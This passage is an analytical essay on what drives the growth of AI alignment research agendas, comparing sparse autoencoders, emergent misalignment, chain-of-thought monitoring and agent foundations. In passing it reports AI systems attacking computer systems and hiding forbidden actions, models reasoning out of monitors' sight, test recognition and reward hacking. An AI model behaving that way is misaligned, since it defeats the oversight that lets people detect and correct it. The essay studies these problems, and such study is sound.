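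In his essay, Amodei strongly encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He added that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations, and that competitors who didn't want this "should invest more" too. Earlier in the essay, he gave mortgage assessments as an example of decisions that companies must legally be able to explain.

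This appeals to the fear of missing out, as in the worked example above, and it would work on any executive who thought the method had some chance of succeeding. It is also a strange thing to tell competitors if the company mainly wants the advantage for itself. The simplest reading is that Amodei wanted more interpretability research even if Anthropic lost some of its lead. A less generous reading is that he expected competitors to do little and knew that customers and recruits would read the essay too. The essay's section on researchers ends by mentioning open jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team.

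Commercial success only partly shows whether an interpretability method works. A company that uses interpretability to repair a model will notice if the repair fails. But a lender that needs an explanation for a regulator may be satisfied with one that sounds right, and Heap and colleagues had already found that sparse autoencoders on randomised networks could produce readable latents. Companies could therefore profit from selling plausible explanations for some time before anyone checked whether they were faithful.

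Amodei also wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it was too early to mandate the tests themselves, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for. He hoped disclosure would let companies learn from one another and start a "race to the top". In such a race, a company with nothing to disclose would look careless next to one with a long section on its dictionaries, and would feel pressure to do similar work even if the dictionaries had found no problems.

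There is no evidence that the appeal worked. DeepMind had moved away from basic SAE research a month earlier and did not reverse the decision. OpenAI's interest in interpretability became very visible in 2026, but this seems to have had more to do with its own models than with the appeal.

### Investors and Goodfire

Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. The best-known is Goodfire, where Cammarata works. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects figures from other sources, Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The site lists worldwide spending on interpretability research as $50–100 million a year. The April 2025 round therefore equalled at least half a year of the field's spending, although a company would normally spread the money over several years.

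The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The potential price of more than $5 billion was over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

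The timing suggests that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire because it needed the company's expertise, rather than because its rival Anthropic had backed Goodfire. OpenAI had incidents to explain, and Goodfire sold expertise in explaining them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI could evidently get some of Goodfire's expertise without buying the company. The arrangement also raises a question about independence, since Goodfire had recently discussed selling itself to the company it was assessing. OpenAI's rules for the programme include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

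Investment in alignment startups depends only partly on research results. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose methods had never found anything. But they can also profit if a large laboratory buys the company for its staff, and a buyer in a hurry may care more about experienced people than about any one method. Their investment pays for new jobs, and so for new mentors and fellows.

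Competition between laboratories need not fund dictionary learning. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee who disputes the need for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A large purchase of Goodfire would have been very good for interpretability as a whole, but it would also have given more weight to one of the strongest challenges to the premise of SAEs.

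### DeepMind leaves and Anthropic stays

DeepMind left dictionary learning in March 2025, while Anthropic was still expanding its work there, and published the results that had persuaded it to leave. In his talk, Nanda also attributed the change to practical tests. If rivalry had been keeping the laboratories in the field, DeepMind would have found it hard to leave at that point.

Influence between laboratories can also shrink an agenda. Nanda opened the same talk with Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which he admired, and concluded that the ambitious methods had not helped. Anthropic's result came too late to have caused DeepMind's March decision, but it supported the wider change the team announced in December 2025.

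In that announcement, the Google DeepMind team said it now chose problems partly by comparative advantage. Nanda explained this as choosing work where interpretability researchers have something to offer that other safety researchers lack, such as experience with a model's internal states. A team that follows this rule will sometimes leave a topic because others can study it better, whereas a team driven by rivalry would stay because a competitor was strong there.

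Anthropic took much longer to change course. Its May 2026 updates still included work on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour, but its October update was entirely about an extension of the Jacobian lens.

In a post on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained the team's new priorities. The post describes a change that had taken place "over the past year", so the change seems to have started at roughly the time that DeepMind published its own statement. It went in a similar direction, towards work that could help with safety soon.

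Lindsey mostly cites what the team needs to do, which is to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

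Another reason is that the usual way of monitoring a model, reading its answers and written reasoning, may become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers need methods that examine internal states.

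These are results about the models, not about dictionary learning. Lindsey cites OpenAI only as evidence of a problem that both companies have, not for a method that Anthropic needs to match. These reasons also don't depend on SAEs having lost to probes, although the tests had been public for well over a year. The tests may still have mattered to Anthropic, because a team that still expected its dictionaries to solve these problems would have had less reason to change its plans, and companies rarely publicize their disappointments.

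Anthropic may also have been following DeepMind. The dates roughly fit this explanation, but the teams' stated reasons better fit the idea that both responded independently to the same developments in the models. Nanda said in 2025 that models had only recently become capable enough for researchers to study behaviour such as recognising a test, and Lindsey's incidents involve even more capable models. The two teams were studying similar systems and had similar duties to their employers, so similar plans are not surprising.

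The new priorities are also compatible with Amodei's 2027 target of detecting most problems in a model, since a probe or a Jacobian lens that caught them would meet it as well as an SAE would.

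## Whether the same forces explain other agendas

Dictionary learning gained a good story, famous advocates, free tools, fellowships and jobs within a short time, so we can't tell from its history alone which of them helped it grow. Emergent misalignment, chain-of-thought monitoring and agent foundations each had some of these and lacked others, so comparing them provides a rough test.

### Emergent misalignment

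In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they had found by accident. After they fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) to write insecure code, the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It was a surprise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict it.

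The experiment also takes little compute. Each training run for *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with about twelve hours for the small SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained. A student with an idea for a new dataset could find out within a morning whether it had the same effect.

Many people have studied emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) discusses 20 follow-up papers, 11 from 2025 and nine from 2026. Shallow Review's list for the year to November 2025 has 17 papers on the topic. Neither count can include *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which was published in November 2026 and tested 13 datasets on eight open models.

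Researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and unpopular tastes in music. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) produced it without training, by putting narrow examples in the prompt. Others looked for the cause inside the models, including Wang and colleagues, who used SAEs and so gave dictionary learning a new application. A forum post, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, listed research questions, and a commenter pointed readers to Open Philanthropy's request for research proposals. A newcomer could therefore find a dataset, a model, a list of questions and a possible funder, much as in Fujimura's standardised package.

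The measurements were less solid than one would expect from the number of papers. The original test had only eight questions, and a language model judged the answers. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports a similar problem with ordinary, benign datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the usual method overcounts.

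*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a different problem, in which an encouraging result came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

There is still evidence that the effect is real. Li and colleagues could partly predict it before any training. They averaged the original model's internal states on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the average tended to draw more evil answers after fine-tuning, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73, compared with about −0.07 for the original models. Rewriting the training data in another format with the same content cut the effect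 by about half.

People joined this agenda partly for a good reason, since attempts to reproduce the effect could have failed but mostly succeeded. If the effect had been an artefact of the judge, the agenda would still have grown for a while, because even a student who fine-tuned a model on harmless data would have found a few per cent of "misaligned" answers to write up.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

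Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) urged the field to study this kind of monitoring and avoid losing the ability to do it by accident. The paper had 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Four other well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed it. Nanda and Hendrycks, who disagree about interpretability, both signed it.

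They gave two reasons to expect the written reasoning to be informative. The first is that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, passes information only upwards through its layers while it produces a token. To do a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model must write down an intermediate result and read it back. The second is that models often write down their plans even when they don't need to, and some that were about to cheat had written "Let's hack".

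Both could disappear. Heavier reinforcement learning might push the text away from readable English, and training a model to produce nice-looking reasoning might teach it to hide the rest. New designs might let models reason at length in their internal states. The paper therefore asked developers to

- build tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning,
- publish the results in system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, and
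- weigh the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it, for example by going back to an earlier version if the reasoning became harder to monitor.

The signatories deliberately didn't ask companies to show the reasoning to users, since embarrassing examples might push companies into training it to look safe.

Some of this followed quickly. By October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains what a reader needs to reach the answer). Anyone can get the scores by giving a published prompt to a capable language model. In the same month, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) listed what researchers would have to establish before a company could base a safety argument on monitoring,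 and linked to prediction markets on its assumptions. Shallow Review lists 17 papers for the year and estimates that 10 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on the agenda. OpenAI's 2026 admission about GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is the kind of disclosure the paper requested, although OpenAI might have published it anyway.

The agenda predates the paper. Korbak and colleagues cite monitoring experiments from earlier in 2025 and 2023 tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The joint statement therefore did not influence some of the 17 papers, and the others may have cited it without being influenced by it.

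Forty-one co-authors are weaker evidence for an outsider than 41 separate judgements, because many of them work together. But several were asking their own employers to accept a constraint, which is more persuasive than inventors praising their own invention. The constraint was mild, since they mostly asked developers to "consider" the effects of their decisions.

Earlier experiments also suggested that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could catch more misbehaviour than a baseline monitor that sees only its actions. The signatories acknowledged that harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety. The work is worth doing whether or not a model turns out to hide its reasoning, because either finding would be about as useful as the other.

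### Agent foundations

Agent foundations tries to work out mathematically what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and when it would keep that goal while changing itself. Arb Research, which produces the Shallow Review, describes the theory of change for agent foundations as understanding these things rigorously, then using the theory to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. This story appeals strongly to anyone who expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, since tests on today's models might reveal little about such a system.

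The agenda had well-known advocates long before SAEs existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set it out and promoted it. Yet Shallow Review lists ten papers for 2025 and gives no estimate of how many people work on it. For related theoretical agendas, such as natural abstractions (a theory of why different minds might form the same concepts), it mostly estimates one to ten full-time equivalents each.

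Newcomers can enter agent foundations through routes such as the ILIAD conference, the PIBBSS fellowship and the MATS stream that got Kosoy a researcher. But there are no ready-made components to download, and few projects fit into ten weeks. In the comments on the essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader says that BlueDot, which runs a popular introductory course, has dropped its agent foundations module. Another recalls working on the hard problems alone and unfunded several times, and burning out each time.

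A third commenter suggests instead that the advocates themselves did the damage, because MIRI essentially declared defeat and many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. If that is right, agent foundations doesn't show that advocates are unimportant, and may show that they can shrink an agenda as well as grow it.

The lack of evidence would also explain a lot. One critic in the same discussion calls the work "a castle in the clouds" and thinks the community's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Defenders reply that idealised assumptions are normal in science, and that machine learning also relies on theorems about networks of unlimited size. That is true, but machine learning also has thousands of experiments, while someone working on agent foundations can go for years without learning whether an idea is any good.

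### Two counts that disagree

The two best sources on the size of agendas rank them differently. One is the dataset of conference papers that also traced authors' links to safety organisations. Its classifier separated AI safety papers from three neighbouring classes (truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities). It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026.

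Interpretability has the most papers, with 657, or 28%. It overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, in 2023. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers of that autumn can't have caused this, because the three conferences had already chosen their papers for the year. So the wider field was growing before dictionary learning became popular.

Shallow Review covers a single year and includes preprints and blog posts. The table lists some of the conference topics beside the closest entries in Shallow Review. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, as in emergent misalignment.

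| Conference topic | Papers, 2019 to mid-2026 | Closest Shallow Review entry | Papers, year to November 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| | | Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Safeguards | 6 | 100+ |
| Monitoring | 53 | Chain-of-thought monitoring | 17 | 10–100 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Agent foundations | 10 | no estimate |
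| Control | 9 | Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Model organisms | 5 | Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 |

Agent foundations has three times as many conference papers as control, but control has more than twice as many papers in Shallow Review's list. Part of the reason is that control researchers write many preprints and forum posts. The counts also depend on the classifier, which had to give each paper a single label. A paper that uses SAEs to explain emergent misalignment could count as interpretability, alignment training or model organisms. Afonin and colleagues' paper isn't in the dataset because it appeared at ACL, a language-processing conference. We can therefore learn very little about research on emergent misalignment from the small total for model organisms.

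The workforce estimates are also flawed. They are quick guesses, and Shallow Review's *Methodology* notes say that people can appear under several agendas, so the estimates should not be added up. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists 30 to 60 full-time equivalents but only three papers. The entry for "other interpretability" has the same estimate and appears to have the same leading names, so the survey has probably counted some people twice. Even without double counting, the number of papers and the number of people measure different things. A company team that builds safeguards may employ over a hundred people and publish very little, while a few students who each use an afternoon's computing can produce many papers.

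### The tractability argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024), a theorist who works on natural abstractions, gives a general explanation for which agendas get big. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. The essay makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

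Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment work avoids the problems that stand between humanity and survival, and links to arguments elsewhere. Critics question this premise. One points out that the lists of core problems Wentworth relies on all differ, and that Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. If theorists can't agree on what the hard part is, someone who sticks to one candidate may spend years on the wrong problem or a doomed approach. This commenter guesses that such stubbornness has done as much harm as streetlighting.

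The most useful part of the essay is its account of selection. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its answers hide it. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He gets some small results, feels encouraged and keeps his funding. Anyone can see that Bob has results, but nobody can easily measure whether they matter.

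To illustrate how strong this filter can be, suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem and 20% of those on the hard one have something to show, and everyone else leaves. After two years, 64 people are left on the easy problem and four on the hard one. These numbers would be the same whichever problem mattered more, so tractability passes the counterfactual test for a non-evidential driver. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

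One commenter objects to the example itself, arguing that no theorem rules out progress on latent knowledge or debate, so Alice may have given up at the first difficulty. Another thinks Alice and Bob both acted sensibly. In a later review of the essay, a critic says that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Peirce would partly agree, since he thought easy trials should come early. But his point about diminishing returns also applies, so Bob's hundredth small result on debate is harder to justify than his first.

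Wentworth then argues that company leaders favour theories of safety under which they can keep building more powerful AI. Even the critical reviewer agrees that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. This is plausible, but it explains companies' choice of agendas better than it explains what independent researchers do.

Another claim is that newcomers flinch from the hard part of a problem when they see no way to start, and find a reason to do something easier. Some readers doubted that this happens, since people in the field get credit for pointing out new difficulties. Another reader replied that it certainly does, and that people had said so openly five years earlier. A reader who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. These are all impressions, and from the outside, flinching looks much like a sensible judgement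 that a problem isn't ready to be worked on.

The weakest claim is about recruitment. Wentworth blames student clubs for bringing in undergraduates who lack the skill to make progress on hard problems, and would rather recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc. A commenter with MATS figures replied that only about 20% of the program's recent fellows had been undergraduates and that student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. Others asked whether physicists had in fact made progress on the hard problems. Better-qualified recruits would also still face funders who want to see results.

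Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's SAE paper, replied that shallow-looking work can turn out to be the right path. For years, he said, many language researchers dismissed neural networks as surface imitation, and the papers that mattered most in hindsight, such as those on GPT-2, were unpopular or ignored at the time. Wentworth answered that every field has plenty of bad work, and that the problem in alignment is which bad work spreads. But he agreed that interpretability, the field's largest topic, was different. He thought it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected.

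### The four agendas compared

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| | Dictionary learning | Emergent misalignment | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Advocates | Strong | Moderate | Very strong | Strong, then discouraging |
| Open tools and quick projects | Strong from 2024 | Strong | Strong | Weak |
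| Fellowships and jobs | Strong | Some | Some, mainly at companies | Few |
| Rivalry between laboratories | Weak | None evident | None evident | None evident |
| Early evidence | Readable latents, few practical tests | A reproducible effect of uncertain size | Monitors that caught stated plans | Little that anyone could test |
| Growth | Large | Fast | Fast | Small |

Quick projects seem closest to being necessary, because every agenda that grew had them and agent foundations lacked them. If they are necessary, it is probably only for researchers outside the companies. Arb Research puts iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models after their main training, at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". Most of these people are paid to work on their employers' own models, so their projects don't need to be quick or have public tools.

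Advocates, fellowships and ordinary jobs all seem to help an agenda grow. A good story is clearly not enough on its own. It may be necessary, but that can't be tested with these cases because nearly every alignment agenda has one. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't seem to contribute, since the only agenda that rival laboratories promoted together grew quickly.

Four hand-picked agendas can't prove much of this. If a coin toss had decided whether each of the five drivers was present in each agenda, there would still be a 28% chance that at least one driver matched the pattern of growth perfectly. The choice is also biased, because few people have heard of agendas that had free tools and a fellowship but didn't grow. Agent foundations lacked both quick projects and early evidence, so we can't tell from this comparison which absence kept it small. Dictionary learning in 2024 comes closest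 to separating the two, since it had plenty of quick projects and hardly any practical tests, and it still grew.

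## What an agenda's size tells an outsider

Many outsiders learn that an agenda is growing well before they can judge its results. A student may find that several of her friends work on it, or a grant-maker may receive more applications to fund it. What they should conclude from this growth depends mostly on how often agendas grow even when their methods don't work.

### What growth is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an outsider gives a new method a 30% chance of being useful, and thinks that an agenda with a useful method grows 80% of the time. Let *g* be the chance that an agenda grows when its method is useless. After seeing growth, the outsider's estimate should be

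$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{growth}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times g}$$

| Chance of growth if the method is useless (*g*) | Estimate after growth | Estimate after no growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 75% | 31% | 26% |

In the last row, learning whether an agenda grew barely changes the outsider's estimate of whether its methods work. If useless methods attract people that easily, dismissing an agenda because it stayed small is much the same mistake as trusting one because it grew.

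Nobody has measured *g* for alignment agendas, but every cause of growth other than results raises it. For dictionary learning in 2024 it was probably above 50%, because downloaded SAEs would have given students readable latents to write up whether or not the method worked. On these figures, that year's growth should have raised an outsider's estimate from 30% to about 41% at most. Growth is stronger evidence when an agenda has slow experiments and few fellowship places, since fewer people would accept those conditions for a method that finds nothing.

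An outsider can also easily count the same growth several times. In the invented fellowship loop, one company's expansion produced years of growth without any new results. An outsider who took *g* as 50% and treated three years of that growth as three separate pieces of evidence would go from 30% to 41%, then 52%, then 64%, although only the first step, to 41%, is justified.

### When laboratories follow one another

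Economists have studied a similar problem, in which people learn by watching what others choose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define an information cascade as a situation in which someone who observes others makes the same choice regardless of her private information. The idea goes back to two 1992 papers, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. Both found that sensible people can end up ignoring their private information.

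Suppose three laboratories are deciding whether to adopt a method that has a 50% chance of working. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. They decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the others' test results. A laboratory whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test.

1. Laboratory A gets a positive result, raises its estimate to 67% and adopts the method.
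2. Laboratory B sees this and infers that A's test was positive. Its own test is positive too, so its estimate is 80% and it adopts. If its test had been negative, the two results would have cancelled out and it would have declined.
3. Laboratory C can infer two positive results. A positive test of its own would take its estimate to 89%, and a negative one would take it to 67%. It adopts the method either way.

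An outsider who saw A and B adopt the method should have reached an estimate of 80%. C's decision adds no information, because C would have made the same decision whatever its test showed. The same is true of every later laboratory. If C had published its test result instead, the outsider's estimate would have moved to 89% after a positive result or 67% after a negative one.

Early luck therefore matters a lot. If the method doesn't work, there is a one in nine chance that A and B both get a misleading positive result. If their results differ, the next laboratory is in the same position as A. With enough laboratories, there is a one in five chance that they will all end up using a method that doesn't work. If 25 laboratories published their tests instead, the majority of the results would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Banerjee calls the outcome inefficient for this reason, although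 each laboratory acted reasonably.

The boom in SAEs fits this model only partly. The laboratories published papers, so others could see their latents as well as their decisions, and Anthropic seems to have started without copying anyone. The laboratories' use of the same test probably mattered more than any tests they kept private. They all judged their dictionaries partly by whether people could interpret the latents, and later work found that impaired SAEs and SAEs trained on untrained networks could pass that test too. Agreement among three laboratories that use the same flawed test is therefore little more evidence than one laboratory's result.

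Cascades can also end suddenly. In the example, everyone's confidence rests on two modest tests. If a public test that is right nine times in ten came back negative, the estimate would fall from 80% to 31%, and the laboratories would all drop the method together. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why whole populations abruptly change their behaviour. Opinion about SAEs turned abruptly in March 2025, but published work on them kept growing, so at most part of the field behaved this way.

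### The case for over-investment

An agenda is over-invested when people put more effort into it than its expected value justified, given the alternatives and what they knew at the time. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. Some premises of their argument are much stronger than others.

They began by observing that the community, including their own team, had put a lot of its energy into SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels had just called SAEs the hot topic of the previous year and a half.

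The DeepMind team then argued that the hope of transforming the rest of interpretability was the best justification for so much effort on SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, discussed this with members of the team on X and copied the exchange to LessWrong. Marks had treated SAEs as a clever way of grouping a model's internal states, and had hoped that even a vague understanding would be of some use. He came to see that many people, perhaps most, had hoped for much more: "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. Marks agreed that these people needed to change their views substantially.

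The next premise is that SAEs are unlikely to transform the field. Nanda gave three reasons in the exchange:

- several attempts at practical tasks had failed,
- SAEs had flaws of their own, such as missing concepts and latents that stayed inactive on many examples of what they supposedly represented, and
- most of the successes were in discovery or seemed contrived.

Marks objected to how much this argument relied on DeepMind's probing experiment, since even a perfect SAE might lose to a probe. He thought the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but such a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection does not undermine Nanda's broader point that there are few clear successes.

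One early success has also become less impressive. Marks reported in the exchange that simply deleting gendered words from the text does well at removing bias from the classifier that he and his colleagues had corrected with SAE latents.

Smith and colleagues were more cautious about future SAEs, because it's very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix. They pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

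The weakest premise is that the same people would have done more good elsewhere. DeepMind's team planned to move to model diffing, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length. Google DeepMind later judged that studying reasoning models was a much easier way to have a large impact than studying SAEs, because far fewer people had explored reasoning models. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about opportunities in late 2025, and many of the models in question did not exist in early 2024.

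Marks thought some of the results suggested a different misallocation. In his view, a probe used only as a classifier isn't an interpretability method, because it doesn't explain anything. When a probe beats an SAE, he thought, it is usually because the task needed less interpretability than people had assumed. Arthur Conmy, also on DeepMind's team, agreed with most of this and had already moved largely to other work, but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment.

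Potts defends the wider field by listing its practical gains. In 2013, for example, researchers used a method for visualising image models to find a better image model. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, later led to better designs for another type of language model. None of these gains came from SAEs, so they are a better answer to Marks than to Smith and colleagues.

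### What people could know in early 2024

A research bet can be sound when it is made and look bad a year later. Suppose that in early 2024 SAEs had a 15% chance of a breakthrough worth 100 units, and the best other use of the same people was worth 5. The expected gain from SAEs was 15, so they were the better choice. If tests in 2025 cut the chance to 3%, the expected gain fell to 3 and people should have moved to the other work, but choosing SAEs in 2024 had not been a mistake.

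There were decent reasons for optimism at the time. One participant in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* doubted that anyone could reverse-engineer a large model and thought current work was very far from useful, but the early dictionary learning results had still raised this person's opinion of the field. It also wasn't obvious how strong competing methods were, since Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well an ordinary probe detected harmful intent.

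A sound bet can still attract too many people. In the same example, suppose 20 people would have had a 13% chance of the breakthrough and 60 people a 15% chance. The last 40 people would then have added only 2 units, and would have done better on the alternative worth 5. This would have been over-investment even with the optimistic figures of early 2024. It is unknown whether SAE research had such diminishing returns, but many of the new designs of 2024 competed on the same score, which suggests that it did.

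The clearest mistake that people could have noticed at the time was expanding SAE research before comparing SAEs with probes. Neither of Google DeepMind's main goals in spring 2024 required such a comparison, and Casper's *EIS XIII* pointed out the gap in May. Researchers already knew enough to run the comparisons, and the larger the planned investment, the more useful an early answer would have been. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than the usual one, which is that the first wave of SAE research was reasonable, but the field then grew for about a year without running the tests that should have determined how far it grew.

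### Four replies

Garriga-Alonso thinks the turn against SAEs went too far. He sees them as the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and he thinks nobody will fully understand such a model without finding those concepts. He still considers their errors serious, since SAEs explain only about 80% of the variation in a model's internal states, but he has many ideas for improving them. For example, an SAE could use the preceding words to choose its latents, or researchers could keep adding latents and ruthlessly discard the poor ones.

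This is a good answer to people who say that SAEs are useless, but a weaker one to Smith and colleagues, who also wanted further work on the flaws of SAEs and objected mainly to more competition over reconstruction scores. Garriga-Alonso acknowledges that SAEs did not help in his own research, which used small networks that he could analyse by hand.

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote, in a comment on DeepMind's December 2025 statement, that it is nearly impossible to plan the most important breakthroughs from their expected benefits. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo worried that asking researchers for a theory of impact, and for results within ten years, steers them away from deep questions. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially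 reduce the risk from AI. They eventually traced much of the dispute to Ngo's preference for work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that it was going to succeed.

*In Defense of Curiosity*, by the interpretability researcher David Bau (2025), compares the present to Venice around 1600, when craftsmen made excellent spectacles and Galileo pointed similar lenses at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he was already grappling with whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the story.

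Galileo used his lenses to answer a question that evidence could have settled either way, which is close to what DeepMind's team recommends. The team encourages researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective check on what they have found. It says its members disagree about how much free exploration the field needs.

The rush of researchers into SAEs is also hard to defend with Ngo's argument, even if each of them joined out of curiosity. If nobody can predict where breakthroughs will come from, the field should spread its people over many unusual ideas.

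Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the attempt to understand neural networks completely. He argues that partial methods are like debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, while full understanding would be like using a debugger that exposes all of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people predict whether it will keep working on very different future systems.

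Gao denies that this work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's internal states with what their written explanations predict and see whether the model still performs. On the strictest tests of this kind, every existing technique scores exactly zero, so he sees a lot of room for measurable progress. He compares a 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour, which involved over two dozen of a model's attention heads, with his team's newer explanations of similarly complex behaviours, which involve about half a dozen much smaller parts. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained the newer models to be simple inside.

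A critic replied that no one could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that an ambitious researcher who settles for approximate answers has become a pragmatic one. Whoever is right, Gao defends the aim of interpretability and recommends several methods for reaching it. His argument is a reason to fund ambitious work, but SAEs' share of that money should depend on how they compare with the other methods.

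An agenda can leave behind trained people and useful tools even if its method disappoints. Google DeepMind thinks interpretability researchers learned skills that now help with other safety problems, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizing when it is being tested. These benefits should count in an agenda's favor only to the extent that another agenda would not have produced them. If a year on SAEs and a year on probes would improve a researcher's skills equally, the training is no reason to prefer SAEs.

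### Questions to put to any agenda

An agenda's size is a weak guide, so an outsider learns more by asking about its tests and people. Four such questions usually have public answers.

1. **When did somebody last test the method in a way that it could have failed?** A demonstration that would have looked much the same with a broken method doesn't count. Anthropic's random-network control in 2023 was such a test, and so was DeepMind's prediction about unfamiliar jailbreaks.
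2. **What was the baseline?** It should be the method a sensible person would otherwise use, not another version of the new one.
3. **Who ran the test?** A failure that inventors report about their own method is strong evidence. A success is more convincing from people with nothing to gain by it.
4. **Would the people working on it have other work if it failed?** Researchers who can easily change topic have less reason to read an ambiguous result kindly. DeepMind's team, for instance, had other projects to go to.

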